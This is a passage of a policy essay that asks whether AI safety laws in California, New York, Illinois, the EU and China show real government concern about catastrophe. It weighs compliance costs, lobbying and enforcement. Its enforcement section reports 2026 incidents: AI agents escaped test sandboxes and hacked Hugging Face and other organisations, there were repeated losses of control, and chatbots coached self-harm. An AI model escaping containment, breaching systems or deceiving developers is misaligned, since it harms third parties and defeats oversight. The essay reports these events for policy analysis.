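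The laws are better evidence about the legislators who voted for them. State legislators had little reason to impress Beijing, so in Jervis's terms their laws are closer to indices than a foreign ministry's statement is. But the evidence is weakened by how much less a state has to lose. If American companies fell behind Chinese ones, the whole country would lose military and diplomatic power, but California's legislature isn't responsible for either. The state mostly risks losing jobs, tax revenue and the goodwill of some very rich companies.

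California's legislators apparently expected even that cost to be small, since they wrote into SB 53 a finding that the major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily. In New York and Illinois, large developers also pay the regulator's expenses, so neither state spends much of its own money.

SB 315 passed the Illinois House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to Anintent, a blog that cites NBC News. Such margins show that support crosses party lines, but legislators also agree easily on a law that puts little burden on their state.

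Fiefia's case is more persuasive because he risked his own political position by defying a White House of his own party. This fits the idea, described earlier, that policymakers look for counterparts who have taken such risks. In June he beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5 percent of the vote, but a primary result has many causes, and his bill also covered child safety.

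Public opinion is similarly hard to interpret. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, but some of those voters may have been angry about data centres' electricity use and never have thought about loss of control.

The views of American voters and legislators matter to a foreign government mainly because presidents change. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and a worthwhile AI agreement would need to outlast it. A Chinese official could reasonably think that a bipartisan group of state legislators, and the two dozen or more House members in a new AI safety caucus, make it somewhat more likely that a later president will be concerned about catastrophic risk. The same official could also conclude from the division among American politicians that one president's promise is unreliable,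 because the next may think differently.

The state laws also affect companies even if the president opposes them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California. Yuyuantantian, the Chinese account that wanted proof that American safety rules work on American model companies, could find part of an answer in California's SB 53. But the law mostly requires companies to disclose their precautions, not to slow down, so it does little to raise *p*, the chance in the earlier game that the rival is cautious. Beijing would also notice that the federal government is trying to remove the law.

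### Does preemption mean indifference?

A politician may want to override state AI laws out of dislike for safety rules, or because one national rule seems better than fifty state ones. A politician with the second motive may still fear a catastrophe, since the states that passed safety laws partly accept the same argument. SB 53 gives way wherever federal law preempts it, and California may let developers report incidents under an equivalent federal rule instead. Illinois will also accept a federal substitute, but only if it requires independent audits.

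The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, argues for uniform AI rules. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the association counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. The association estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, nearly all of it in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. That estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. The complaint about conflicting rules is also weak when applied to the frontier laws, which share a definition, a threshold and most of their duties.

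A proposal's replacement for state laws is better evidence of its sponsors' motives than the fact that it would displace them. The 2025 moratorium and the executive order offered no safety duties in return, so both look more like opposition to regulation than a search for one good rule. The June draft paired its freeze with audits twice a year, at a time when no state required any. It may have been too generous to industry, but it plainly wasn't an attempt to leave frontier developers unregulated.

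A national rule can still be weaker than the state laws it replaces. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that compliance with California's law would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. If Congress copied SB 53 and displaced all other state AI safety laws, developers would have one rule, but Illinois would lose its audits. An observer should compare any federal bill with the strictest state law it would remove.

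Reactions to Trahan's floor distinguish the two motives fairly well. Someone who mainly wants safety has reason to support it, while someone who mainly wants uniformity has reason to dislike it, because states could still adopt stricter rules that differ from one another. Obernolte's hesitation is consistent with wanting uniformity and doesn't show that he is indifferent to catastrophe.

The White House's record is harder to explain by a desire for uniform rules alone. It opposed Fiefia's Utah bill when no federal rule was in place, and a month later, in March 2026, it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Calling the bill "unfixable" could simply mean that no amendment can turn a state law into a national one. But a president who expected a catastrophe would probably have tolerated imperfect state rules until a better federal one existed.

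Suppose the probability that a president would fight state safety laws before replacing them is 0.2 if the president is concerned about catastrophic risk and 0.6 if not. These numbers are invented, but with them the fight is as strong evidence against concern as the absence of a rule was in the earlier example. The 0.2 may be too low, since even a frightened president may expect state rules to prevent little harm in a race. The voluntary accord that Trump signed with leading developers in September 2026 is slight evidence of concern.

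Congress could provide a clearer test in 2027 by passing a single national rule with serious audits and no room for stricter state laws. A president whose only objection was to fifty different rules would have good reason to sign it, so a veto would be strong evidence that he objected to the safety duties themselves. A veto of Trahan's version would be weaker evidence, because he could blame the stricter state laws it leaves in place.

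### The climate precedent

Foreign governments have faced a divided United States before, on climate change. On 1 June 2017 Trump announced that the country would leave the Paris Agreement. Five days later Xi Jinping received California's governor, Jerry Brown, in Beijing, and California signed an agreement on clean technology with China's science ministry. Quebec, which had linked its carbon market to California's in 2014, kept the link. The Trump administration sued California in 2019, arguing that the state was conducting its own foreign policy, and lost in federal court in 2020.

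Xi and the government of Quebec evidently thought California worth working with. They could do so without drawing any conclusion about Trump's views, because California's emissions cuts help China and Canada whoever is president. The meeting in Beijing may also have been an easy way for Xi to embarrass Washington, so it is weak evidence that foreign leaders treat state policy as a guide to national intentions.

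State AI laws offer foreign governments less than state climate laws did. A safer model in California reduces a danger that China shares, but Beijing can't measure that benefit the way it can measure emissions. California's SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential and provides only for anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027. Governors also can't limit military AI or bind the country to a treaty.

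Cooperation on technical standards is more realistic. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) says that California's technology department will every year recommend updates to SB 53, based partly on international standards. Foreign governments that help write those standards could therefore influence the rules for American developers without an agreement with the White House.

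## How much do the rules cost the firms they bind?

A Chinese official who wants to know what SB 53 costs OpenAI can't see the company's accounts, but can add up the work the law requires or watch how hard companies fight similar laws. These methods give very different answers, because estimates of the work are tiny and the lobbying has been enormous. Observers can't judge from results yet either. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it is too early to say how the new rules in the EU, South Korea and California will affect the way companies manage risk.

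### Estimates of compliance costs

The EU has argued about the costs of the AI Act since 2021, but the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) says there are "no reliable calculations for compliance costs". Most of the Act had not yet taken effect at the time. In 2021 the Commission estimated costs of about €10,000 per company, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases. That estimate covered only "high-risk" uses of AI, not frontier models.

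The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated that compliance would cost the developer of a frontier model the size of GPT-4 about €1 million. That is 0.22 percent of the €457 million that The Future Society thought a developer had to invest to build GPT-4. The estimate assumed five extra staff on San Francisco salaries for about four months of testing, about €161,000 for an outside evaluation, and €360,000 for documentation and a quality management system (written procedures for checking the developer's own work).

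The Future Society was campaigning for stricter rules, so it had a reason to find low costs, but it priced the European Parliament's draft, the most burdensome version under negotiation. Its percentages are lower because it counted the full price of the chips, which a developer can use again. On that basis, a model at the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations required €234 million, and compliance added 0.42 percent. The European Commission estimated that training such a model costs only tens of millions of euros. If the true figure was €50 million, the same compliance work would add about 2 percent.

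*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites much higher estimates, of up to €400,000 per system or model and up to 17 percent on top of development costs. Percentages that high are more plausible for small products. A €330,000 quality management system adds more than 16 percent to the cost of a €2 million product but only 0.07 percent to the cost of GPT-4.

Analysts disagreed even about whether to count that system. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Ben Mueller included it in his study for the Center for Data Innovation. Commission staff called this "misleading" because most AI companies already had one. The staff were right in principle, since a rule costs a company only what it would not have spent anyway.

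American estimates are no firmer. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked several AI language models how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply with the RAISE Act. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 a year after that. These figures are the models' guesses, and they predate amendments that narrowed the group of developers with the heaviest duties, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 lists costs to state bodies, such as enforcing whistleblower protections, which don't show what companies spend.

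*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) also examined an official estimate for a reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed under Biden. The department expected 5,000 hours of work a year across at most 15 companies, or 333 hours each. Trade groups said this was far too low, and the head of a cryptocurrency payments company put the annual cost at $570,000 to $815,500. A 2018 government review found one federal estimate of this sort that was as much as $270 million too low and another that was more than 12 million hours too high.

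In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander estimates that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test AI models, together spend about $20 million a year, and that a large company might spend $25 million on similar work. He expected GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so testing would add at most 0.1 percent to that cost. Employees of AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested a total of 1 percent.

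| Rule | Source | Estimated cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Parliament's draft | The Future Society | About €1 million for a GPT-4-sized model | 0.22% of investment in the model |
| RAISE Act before amendment | Rinehart | $0.4–1.1 million in the first year | 0.08–0.22% of $500 million revenue |
| Proposed federal reporting rule | Rinehart | About $130,000 a year | 0.03% of $500 million revenue |
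| SB 53, RAISE and similar bills | Astral Codex Ten | $250–750 million, including complexity, staff and delay | 1% of the cost of a training run |

The dollar figures for RAISE and the federal rule are based on $395 an hour, a market rate for software engineers that Rinehart quotes. The revenue figure is the state laws' threshold for a large developer, so the costs would be a far smaller share of revenue for a company like Google.

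### Filing and withdrawal in China

There appears to be no official estimate of what China's filing system costs a company. The paperwork looks light. According to a Guangzhou government guide, companies that file an algorithm must submit a signed commitment, an account of how they manage its safety, a self-assessment and a text for publication. Large models need a separate filing, which goes through the provincial internet regulator to the national one.

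Waiting for a filing to be completed probably costs firms more than preparing the paperwork. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) relays an announcement by Beijing officials, who said that 216 large models in the city had completed the process. If a model sells for a year before a better one replaces it, two months is a sixth of its commercial life. A company loses less than that if it keeps selling its previous model during the wait, or files while still finishing the new one.

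A company that gives up a product reveals more about a rule's cost than an estimate does, because it loses money by doing so. After the new regulation on companion chatbots, companies removed AI agents from Chinese app stores, which Samm Sacks presents as an effort to go beyond what the regulation required. The companies evidently expected keeping the agents to cost more than the agents earned, including the risk of displeasing a regulator. But Sacks doesn't say what the agents earned, and a company loses little by dropping one that made no money.

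### What companies spend on politics

The best-known American fight was over California's SB 1047 in 2024. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the bill was the first American proposal to require AI companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, which urged Californians to contact their legislators and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

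SB 53, which became law a year later, left out SB 1047's most demanding parts. According to the law firm ZwillGen, these included safety procedures before training, annual outside audits, incident reports within 72 hours, the ability to shut a model down completely, and fines set as a percentage of computing cost. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* likewise finds that across the states, the strictest bills failed while modest ones that resemble what companies already do became law.

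The maximum fine in New York's RAISE bill fell sharply before the bill became law. As Rinehart described the bill in June 2025, the fine for a first violation would have been 5 percent of a developer's computing costs. That could exceed $1 billion on a $25 billion training run. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) gives the final maximum as $3 million for a repeat violation, which is 0.6 percent of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million a year.

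AI companies and their investors also spent heavily before the 2026 elections. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise unlimited money for election campaigns). Transformer reported before the midterms that the group had raised over $100 million to back candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda". Meta launched two more super PACs for state politics, one to influence AI policy in California.

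At Rinehart's highest estimate, $100 million would cover a year of RAISE Act compliance for about 90 companies. There are far fewer than 90 frontier developers, so the donors must have wanted more than savings on compliance. A company that pays $10 million to raise a bill's chance of defeat by 10 percentage points must value that defeat at $100 million or more. But an observer can't infer how much donors value a bill's defeat from a super PAC's budget, because they also care about other issues, such as data centres and copyright.

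In Europe, companies' threats have been a poor guide to costs. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri 2025) cites a May 2023 Reuters report that OpenAI might leave the EU if regulation proved too strict. Two years later, OpenAI signed the Code of Practice. Meta refused to sign, but that doesn't show the Code was expensive either, because *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* points out that staying out may cost a company more. Meta's refusal looks more like a protest against the direction of European policy.

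### Why lobbying misleads

Companies may fight a cheap rule because they expect expensive ones to follow. Scott Alexander accepts in Astral Codex Ten that activists start with small requests and move on to larger ones. Rohit Krishnan gives this danger more weight in his reply, *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, in Strange Loop Canon. He points to finance after 2008 and aviation after the September 11 attacks, where sensible rules created a regulatory apparatus that kept growing.

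A company may also support a costly rule that hurts its competitors more. In The Future Society's figures, compliance takes up about 19 times as large a share of the investment in a model trained with 10²⁴ operations as in one trained with 10²⁶, because costs such as documentation don't grow with the model. This tactic is less effective under the American state laws, which exempt smaller developers from most of the duties.

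In China, corporate opposition is hard to see. Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly against the 2023 draft rules on generative AI, and they could hardly have campaigned publicly against the internet regulator. Americans would be wrong to infer from the lack of public protest that the rules cost Chinese firms little.

Lobbying is better evidence of the political risk to legislators who pass a rule than of the rule's cost to firms. A legislator who supports a safety law while a $100 million fund backs its opponents may lose office, even if compliance would cost OpenAI almost nothing. But the 110 to 0 vote for SB 315 in the Illinois House suggests that few legislators there saw much risk in supporting it.

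### Cheap rules and convincing rules

Astral Codex Ten mainly argues that safety laws cost too little to make the United States lose a race with China. Alexander starts with a tenfold American advantage in computing power. He adds 1 percent to training costs for the current laws and perhaps another 1 percent for the next round, which cuts the advantage to about 9.8 times. He equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. If the lead grows with the logarithm of the computing advantage, the extra 2 percent shortens it by three to six days.

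This low cost is a good reason to pass such laws, but it makes them poor evidence of concern. A government that saw no risk of catastrophe might easily give up less than a week of its lead to please voters or look responsible abroad. When advocates insist at home that the cost is close to zero, foreign governments, including China's, can infer that it probably doesn't exceed the rule's other benefits, such as pleasing voters. Rinehart quotes Alex Bores, who wrote New York's bill, as saying that it "will not require many changes" from what most AI companies were already doing.

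A rule with only small drawbacks for the government can show that the government is concerned about catastrophe, but falls far short of showing that it would give up a lead. Suppose the drawbacks amount to 1 unit and the benefits, apart from averting the catastrophe, amount to 0.5. Enacting the rule then shows only that the government values averting the catastrophe at 0.5 or more. The other benefits are also unlikely to be so small when safety laws pass almost unanimously.

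Abiri argues that good rules often speed up innovation by reducing uncertainty, and he credits environmental standards with creating Tesla and BYD. If he is right, even a government with no fear of AI should want safety rules, so adopting them doesn't show that it is afraid. But one of the reviews he cites finds that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness, which is better evidence that rules do little harm than that they help.

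Opponents who exaggerate a rule's cost make it look like stronger evidence of concern. If Newsom had signed SB 1047 and Chinese officials had believed stopsb1047.com's claims about its cost, they would have had strong evidence that he feared a catastrophe.

### Disclosure, liability and delay

One reply to the dilemma is that estimates miss the real costs. Krishnan argues in Strange Loop Canon that evaluators and lawyers slow down everyone they work with. He cites Facebook, where about 2,000 of 80,000 employees work in the legal department and, he says, strain the business by far more than their 2.5 percent share. Alexander replied there by quoting his original post, which had already said that most of the cost would be in complexity and staff. Neither measured the slowdown. Krishnan relies on an analogy, and Alexander relies on what unnamed employees told him.

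Disclosure lets competitors read how a developer tests its models. But the leading developers were publishing safety frameworks before any state required them. Disclosure can also serve a government that only wants to win the AI race. Astral Codex Ten notes that SB 53 makes developers report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and the same protection keeps out Chinese spies.

Liability for catastrophe is a flawed signal of concern because it looks cheapest to unconcerned governments, the ones a costly signal is supposed to deter. Suppose a law would make a developer pay $10 billion after a catastrophe. A government that puts the chance of one at 1 percent expects the law to cost its industry $100 million, while a government that thinks catastrophe impossible expects it to cost nothing and can enact it freely.

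Samm Sacks reports that Chinese academics with government links have proposed making AI providers prove that they did not cause a harm, instead of making the injured party prove that the provider did. This could cost companies a great deal, but mostly for everyday harms such as driverless car accidents, so it would be little evidence of concern about catastrophe.

Of these burdens, delay is the most promising as evidence of concern. A law that held up American training by two months would use up ten to twenty times as much of the lead as Alexander's 2 percent, and an unconcerned government would be very unlikely to accept that. China's two-month filing, however, delays the sale of a model that already exists. The company loses revenue in the meantime, but China still has the model and the people who built it, so the delay harms the government much less than the company. None of the American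 state laws makes a developer wait for permission to train. SB 1047 came closer by requiring safety procedures before training began, but that was one of the requirements California dropped.

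## Are the rules enforced?

Enforcement is usually better evidence of concern than the text of a law. A government can pass a safety law and then never apply it to the companies it most wants to succeed. Applying it to them is harder, because the officials responsible have to answer for lost investment and for any advantage foreign rivals gain.

In the earlier example, a law with a likelihood ratio of 2 raised an analyst's estimate that a government was concerned from 0.30 to 0.46. Suppose a leading company then openly breaks that law, and that a concerned government would punish the company with probability 0.6 and an unconcerned one with probability 0.15 (these numbers are also invented). A penalty would have a likelihood ratio of 4 and would raise the estimate to 0.77. If the government did nothing, the estimate would fall to 0.29, slightly below its level before the law passed.

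No government appears to have punished a frontier developer yet under a law written for catastrophic AI risk. But the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into real companies' systems showed which authorities were willing to act and which laws they could use.

### Approvals in China

China has the longest record, since its Interim Measures for generative AI date from August 2023. Companies filed 302 services with the CAC, the internet regulator, in 2023 and 2024, but that number, like the other available figures, counts only approvals. An observer therefore can't tell what share of applicants the CAC refused. Even a count of refusals would miss companies that left the business because of the testing requirements.

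The reviews, as outsiders have described them, checked answers to politically sensitive questions. There appears to be no published case of the CAC refusing, removing or fining an AI service because its model could help someone build a weapon or could escape control. The CAC would struggle to bring such a case, because the binding duties don't specifically cover those dangers.

Beijing's earlier actions against Alibaba and Ant Group show that it is willing to hurt a national champion, so timidity is a poor explanation for this gap. If the mandatory standard on AI agents eventually covers dangerous capabilities, foreign governments will have good reason to expect Beijing to enforce it.

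### The EU's first requests

The EU's AI Office has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026. It can fine developers, demand documents, run its own evaluations and order corrections, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Stan adds that the Office can restrict a model's access to the European market.

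The AI Office first used these powers in late August, when it sent two sets of questions to developers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says one set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission has not named the developers that received it. The other set, on copyright and transparency, went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

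Arab48 had described the review of more than 30 companies as covering safety and security measures. Mondaq's account is more detailed, and it fits what Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, wrote in December. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, he says developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their safety duties. The Commission therefore seems to have asked most of the companies about copyright and only some about catastrophic risk.

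Mondaq calls the requests legally binding and says that the AI Office can fine a company for a false or incomplete answer. If the answers are insufficient, the office can do its own evaluation of the model. Mätzler reports that the letters had a milder title, "Simple request for information". Either way, sending them required little of the Commission. In October it was still reviewing the replies. Arab48 noted that the requests did not establish that any company had broken the law.

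A four-month record is too short to show whether the EU will act on what it learns. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). He thinks an order to stop using a system until its provider proves compliance could do more damage than a fine. An observer who counted only fines would miss such orders.

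The AI Office's public complaints tool doesn't cover the duties of general-purpose model developers. A complaint that a developer has neglected systemic risk has to come from an insider, through an anonymous channel, or from a company that builds products on the model. These sources are likely to know more than the public, but an employee who speaks up risks their career, and the company may depend on the developer.

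### SB 53 and the Hugging Face hack

California's SB 53 faced its first serious test in July 2026. While OpenAI was testing experimental models in an environment meant to be isolated, AI agents running on those models reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI, for about two and a half days. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had breached real organisations during cybersecurity tests because a configuration error had left the test environments connected to the internet. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Meta also found that its AI systems had hacked into places they shouldn't have.

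SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

The threshold is high because SB 53 mostly defines incidents by the harm they have already done. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists three categories of this kind: unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury, loss of control of a model that results in death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth category is a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. LawAI's legal analysis of the hack concludes that only the deception category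 could apply, and that it is doubtful whether the hack met all of its conditions. It also says that governments would surely want such information before mass harm occurs.

The same reasoning probably excludes the Anthropic breaches, unless they injured someone or involved deception of that kind. SB 53 therefore did not guarantee that the state would get a report on the best-known loss of control so far. The public learned the details from OpenAI and from outside investigators, who had agreed not to examine whether the company responded properly to what it knew.

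*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, defends the thinking behind SB 53. It argues that the law trusts companies to manage risks but requires them to disclose evidence, so that legislators can write better rules later. Under that approach, the law could succeed without penalties as long as it produced enough information. The report therefore calls on California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, also asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

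The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 in another way, by not following its own safety framework. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the framework required special safeguards against deception and sabotage for models with high cybersecurity risk. The group said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, which reached that risk level, apparently without those safeguards. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the group had misread it. The dispute shows how hard it is to enforce a company's commitments when the company can dispute the meaning of a framework it wrote itself.

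There appears to be no public count of the incident reports California has received under SB 53. The state's annual summaries, when they begin, must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security. Foreign officials may therefore learn how many incidents companies reported but little about any of them.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, instead opened an investigation into the hack. At the end of September he served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over information, and on 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes this as the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks.

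The two claims rest on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which means conduct that harms a whole community. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attorney general's office alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models. It also accuses the company of not following its own internal policies, which is close to what SB 53 forbids. But California could have brought both claims without having passed any AI safety law.

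Bonta's office learned more than OpenAI had disclosed under SB 53. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which KPBS reports is more than the company had disclosed publicly. The state also says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little beyond blog posts, public information and redacted messages. OpenAI says that it has cooperated with the attorney general's office and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

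Suing OpenAI is politically risky for a Californian official. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. That money helped turn a budget deficit of several billion dollars into a surplus. California comes much closer to acting against its own interests by suing OpenAI than the Commission does by sending letters, because OpenAI funds no comparable share of Europe's public spending.

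The risk is limited, though. The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI companies, the total would be $400,000. Counting misled customers instead could make the total far higher, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to the company than the penalties. Bonta may also gain voters' approval, since the suit followed months of public alarm about AI.

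His case doesn't depend on believing that AI could cause a catastrophe. He dismissed talk of rogue AI as science fiction and blamed a company culture that puts growth before safety. An attorney general who worried only about hacking and false advertising could have filed much the same suit. But the complaint also quotes OpenAI employees who warn of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The suit is therefore some evidence that California's legal officers take catastrophic risk seriously, and clearer evidence that they will confront a leading developer.

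Two days after the suit, Governor Newsom released recommendations that would address the gaps the hack had exposed. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that they include wider incident reporting, independent testing during training, and state authority to order the emergency shutdown of a model. The state could also limit the use of AI models to design their successors. These are still only proposals, but enacting and enforcing that limit would be much stronger evidence of concern than SB 53 is, because it could slow California's own companies in the AI race.

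### Other responses to the incidents

The federal government had its own reason to act after OpenAI disclosed in September that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. The White House responded to the wider alarm with a voluntary accord, which six technology executives signed on 29 September. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a statement of principles under which companies promise "robust internal controls".

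The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. But Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so its opening shouldn't count as a response to the attack. The FTC could still use the inquiry to investigate it.

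| Authority | Legal basis | Response | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Office of Emergency Services | SB 53 | Found the Hugging Face hack below the reporting threshold | None |
| California attorney general | Unfair competition and public nuisance law | Investigation, subpoena and lawsuit against OpenAI | No ruling yet |
| Attorneys general of 15 states | Joint demand for information | Asked OpenAI to explain the hack | No penalty reported |
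| White House | None | Voluntary accord with six companies | Promises of internal controls |
| FTC | Federal inquiry that began before the hack became public | Investigation of several developers | No public finding |
| European Commission | AI Act | Questions to developers about safety and security | Replies under review in October |

The Commission's questions about security and outside evaluation came about a month after OpenAI announced the hack. The timing makes a connection plausible, but the AI Office had only just acquired its powers and might have sent similar questions anyway. The CAC official's September warning about models that escape test environments required no sacrifice from Beijing. Action against a Chinese developer for such an escape would be much stronger evidence of concern.

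In the United States and Europe, as in China, much of the enforcement against AI companies concerns what their products show or say to users. Eight American states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had coached people to harm themselves or others. Florida had already sued in June under consumer protection, negligence and nuisance law, according to PPC Land (2026). In January, the European Commission and California opened investigations into sexual images made with xAI's Grok. The Commission used the Digital Services Act, not the AI Act. These cases show that governments will burden AI companies over visible harm to individuals, but a government with no fear of catastrophe would do the same.

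### What a count of penalties leaves out

Penalties can be rare because companies obey. Suppose firms have a 20 percent chance of breaking the rules under a concerned government, which they expect to be strict, and an 80 percent chance under an unconcerned one. If the concerned government punishes 60 percent of breaches and the unconcerned one punishes 15 percent, an observer has a 12 percent chance of seeing a penalty under either government. The likelihood ratio is then 1, even though the concerned government is four times as likely to punish a breach. The observer has to know how many breaches there were to learn anything from penalties.

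Serious incidents help observers judge enforcement because they reveal failures that a regulator could have acted on. But observers hear about incidents selectively. Reuters reports that AI companies often disclosed their agents' escapes weeks or months later, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. A country whose companies and researchers disclose more will appear to have more failures and more unpunished ones. China could look safer than the United States only because outsiders hear less about its laboratories.

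The laws are also new. The New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect, and some models released before August 2025 are still in a transition period under the EU's rules. For now, an observer should give almost no weight to the absence of penalties under these laws, but should give it more weight each year, especially if an obvious breach goes unpunished.

Much enforcement also happens in private, where pressure can change a company's behaviour without a fine. Mätzler says that the AI Office's approach before August 2026 was very cooperative, and Mondaq mentions informal talks with companies about compliance. In California, Bonta obtained binding security commitments from OpenAI when he approved its restructuring in 2025, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). These included an internal committee to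 review the safety of each model.

Outsiders probably miss the most enforcement in China, where companies have little freedom to complain about a regulator. If an American analyst finds no Chinese penalty for a dangerous model, the regulator may have been indifferent, or it may have privately given the company a warning that worked.

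## Do the rules reveal what leaders believe?

A leader can approve an AI safety rule without believing that AI could cause a catastrophe. The rule may serve purposes unrelated to catastrophe, or voters, companies and ministries may want it more than the leader does.

### One rule, several purposes

Governments use AI rules to censor, protect consumers, calm public anger, help local industry and keep control of valuable technology. A government unconcerned about catastrophic risk could enact a rule for any of these reasons, so the rule is weaker evidence of concern.

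In the earlier example, an analyst's estimate that a government was concerned rose from 0.30 to 0.46 on seeing a rule. This assumed that a concerned government would enact the rule with probability 0.8 and an unconcerned one with probability 0.4. Suppose the rule would also make censorship easier, so an unconcerned government would enact it with probability 0.7. The estimate then rises only to

(0.30 × 0.8) / (0.30 × 0.8 + 0.70 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.73 ≈ 0.33.

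A government that wants both censorship and protection from catastrophe might write exactly the same rule as one that wants only censorship. An analyst therefore learns almost nothing from the rule about whether the government is concerned about catastrophe, and shouldn't conclude that it is indifferent. Mixed motives make concern harder to see, but a government that has them may still be very concerned.

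A single clause can be better evidence than the law around it. Suppose a concerned government would include a certain clause with probability 0.5 and an unconcerned one with probability 0.05. Finding the clause raises the estimate from 0.30 to

(0.30 × 0.5) / (0.30 × 0.5 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 0.15 / 0.185 ≈ 0.81.

If the clause is missing, the estimate falls to about 0.18. Such a clause can be informative even when a government sacrifices little to enact it, because it has almost no side benefits that would tempt an unconcerned government to do so.

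### Which clauses give concern away

The Chinese, European and Californian texts all contain clauses of both kinds. The last column below is a rough judgement, not a measurement.

| Clause | Reason an unconcerned government might want it | Strength as evidence of concern |
|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures: public AI products must respect core socialist values | Censorship | None |
| EU AI Act: developers summarise their training data | Copyright | None |
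| SB 53: developers explain how they protect unreleased models from theft | Keeping technology from rivals | Weak |
| China's agent policy: developers detect and block improper behaviour by agents | Reliable products | Weak |
| SB 53: developers send the state summaries of catastrophic risk from models they use internally | Hard to find one | Fairly strong |
| EU Code of Practice: developers assess whether people could lose the ability to shut down a model | Hard to find one | Fairly strong |
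| TC260's framework: models that disable their shutdown script or hide their abilities | Looking responsible abroad | Moderate, since it is only guidance |

The two strongest clauses concern dangers that consumers, artists and censors would not normally complain about. California's legislators had to think that a model could be dangerous before anyone outside the company used it. But a clause shows most directly what its drafters thought, and independent experts drafted the EU's Code, so it shows less directly what governments believe.

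A clause is weaker evidence of concern if legislators could copy it. New York's legislators could take their definition of catastrophic risk from California instead of devising their own. Suppose a ready-made text raises the probability of including the clause to 0.8 for a concerned government and 0.4 for an unconcerned one. Finding the clause then raises the estimated probability that a government is concerned from 0.3 to only 0.46, no more than the original rule did.

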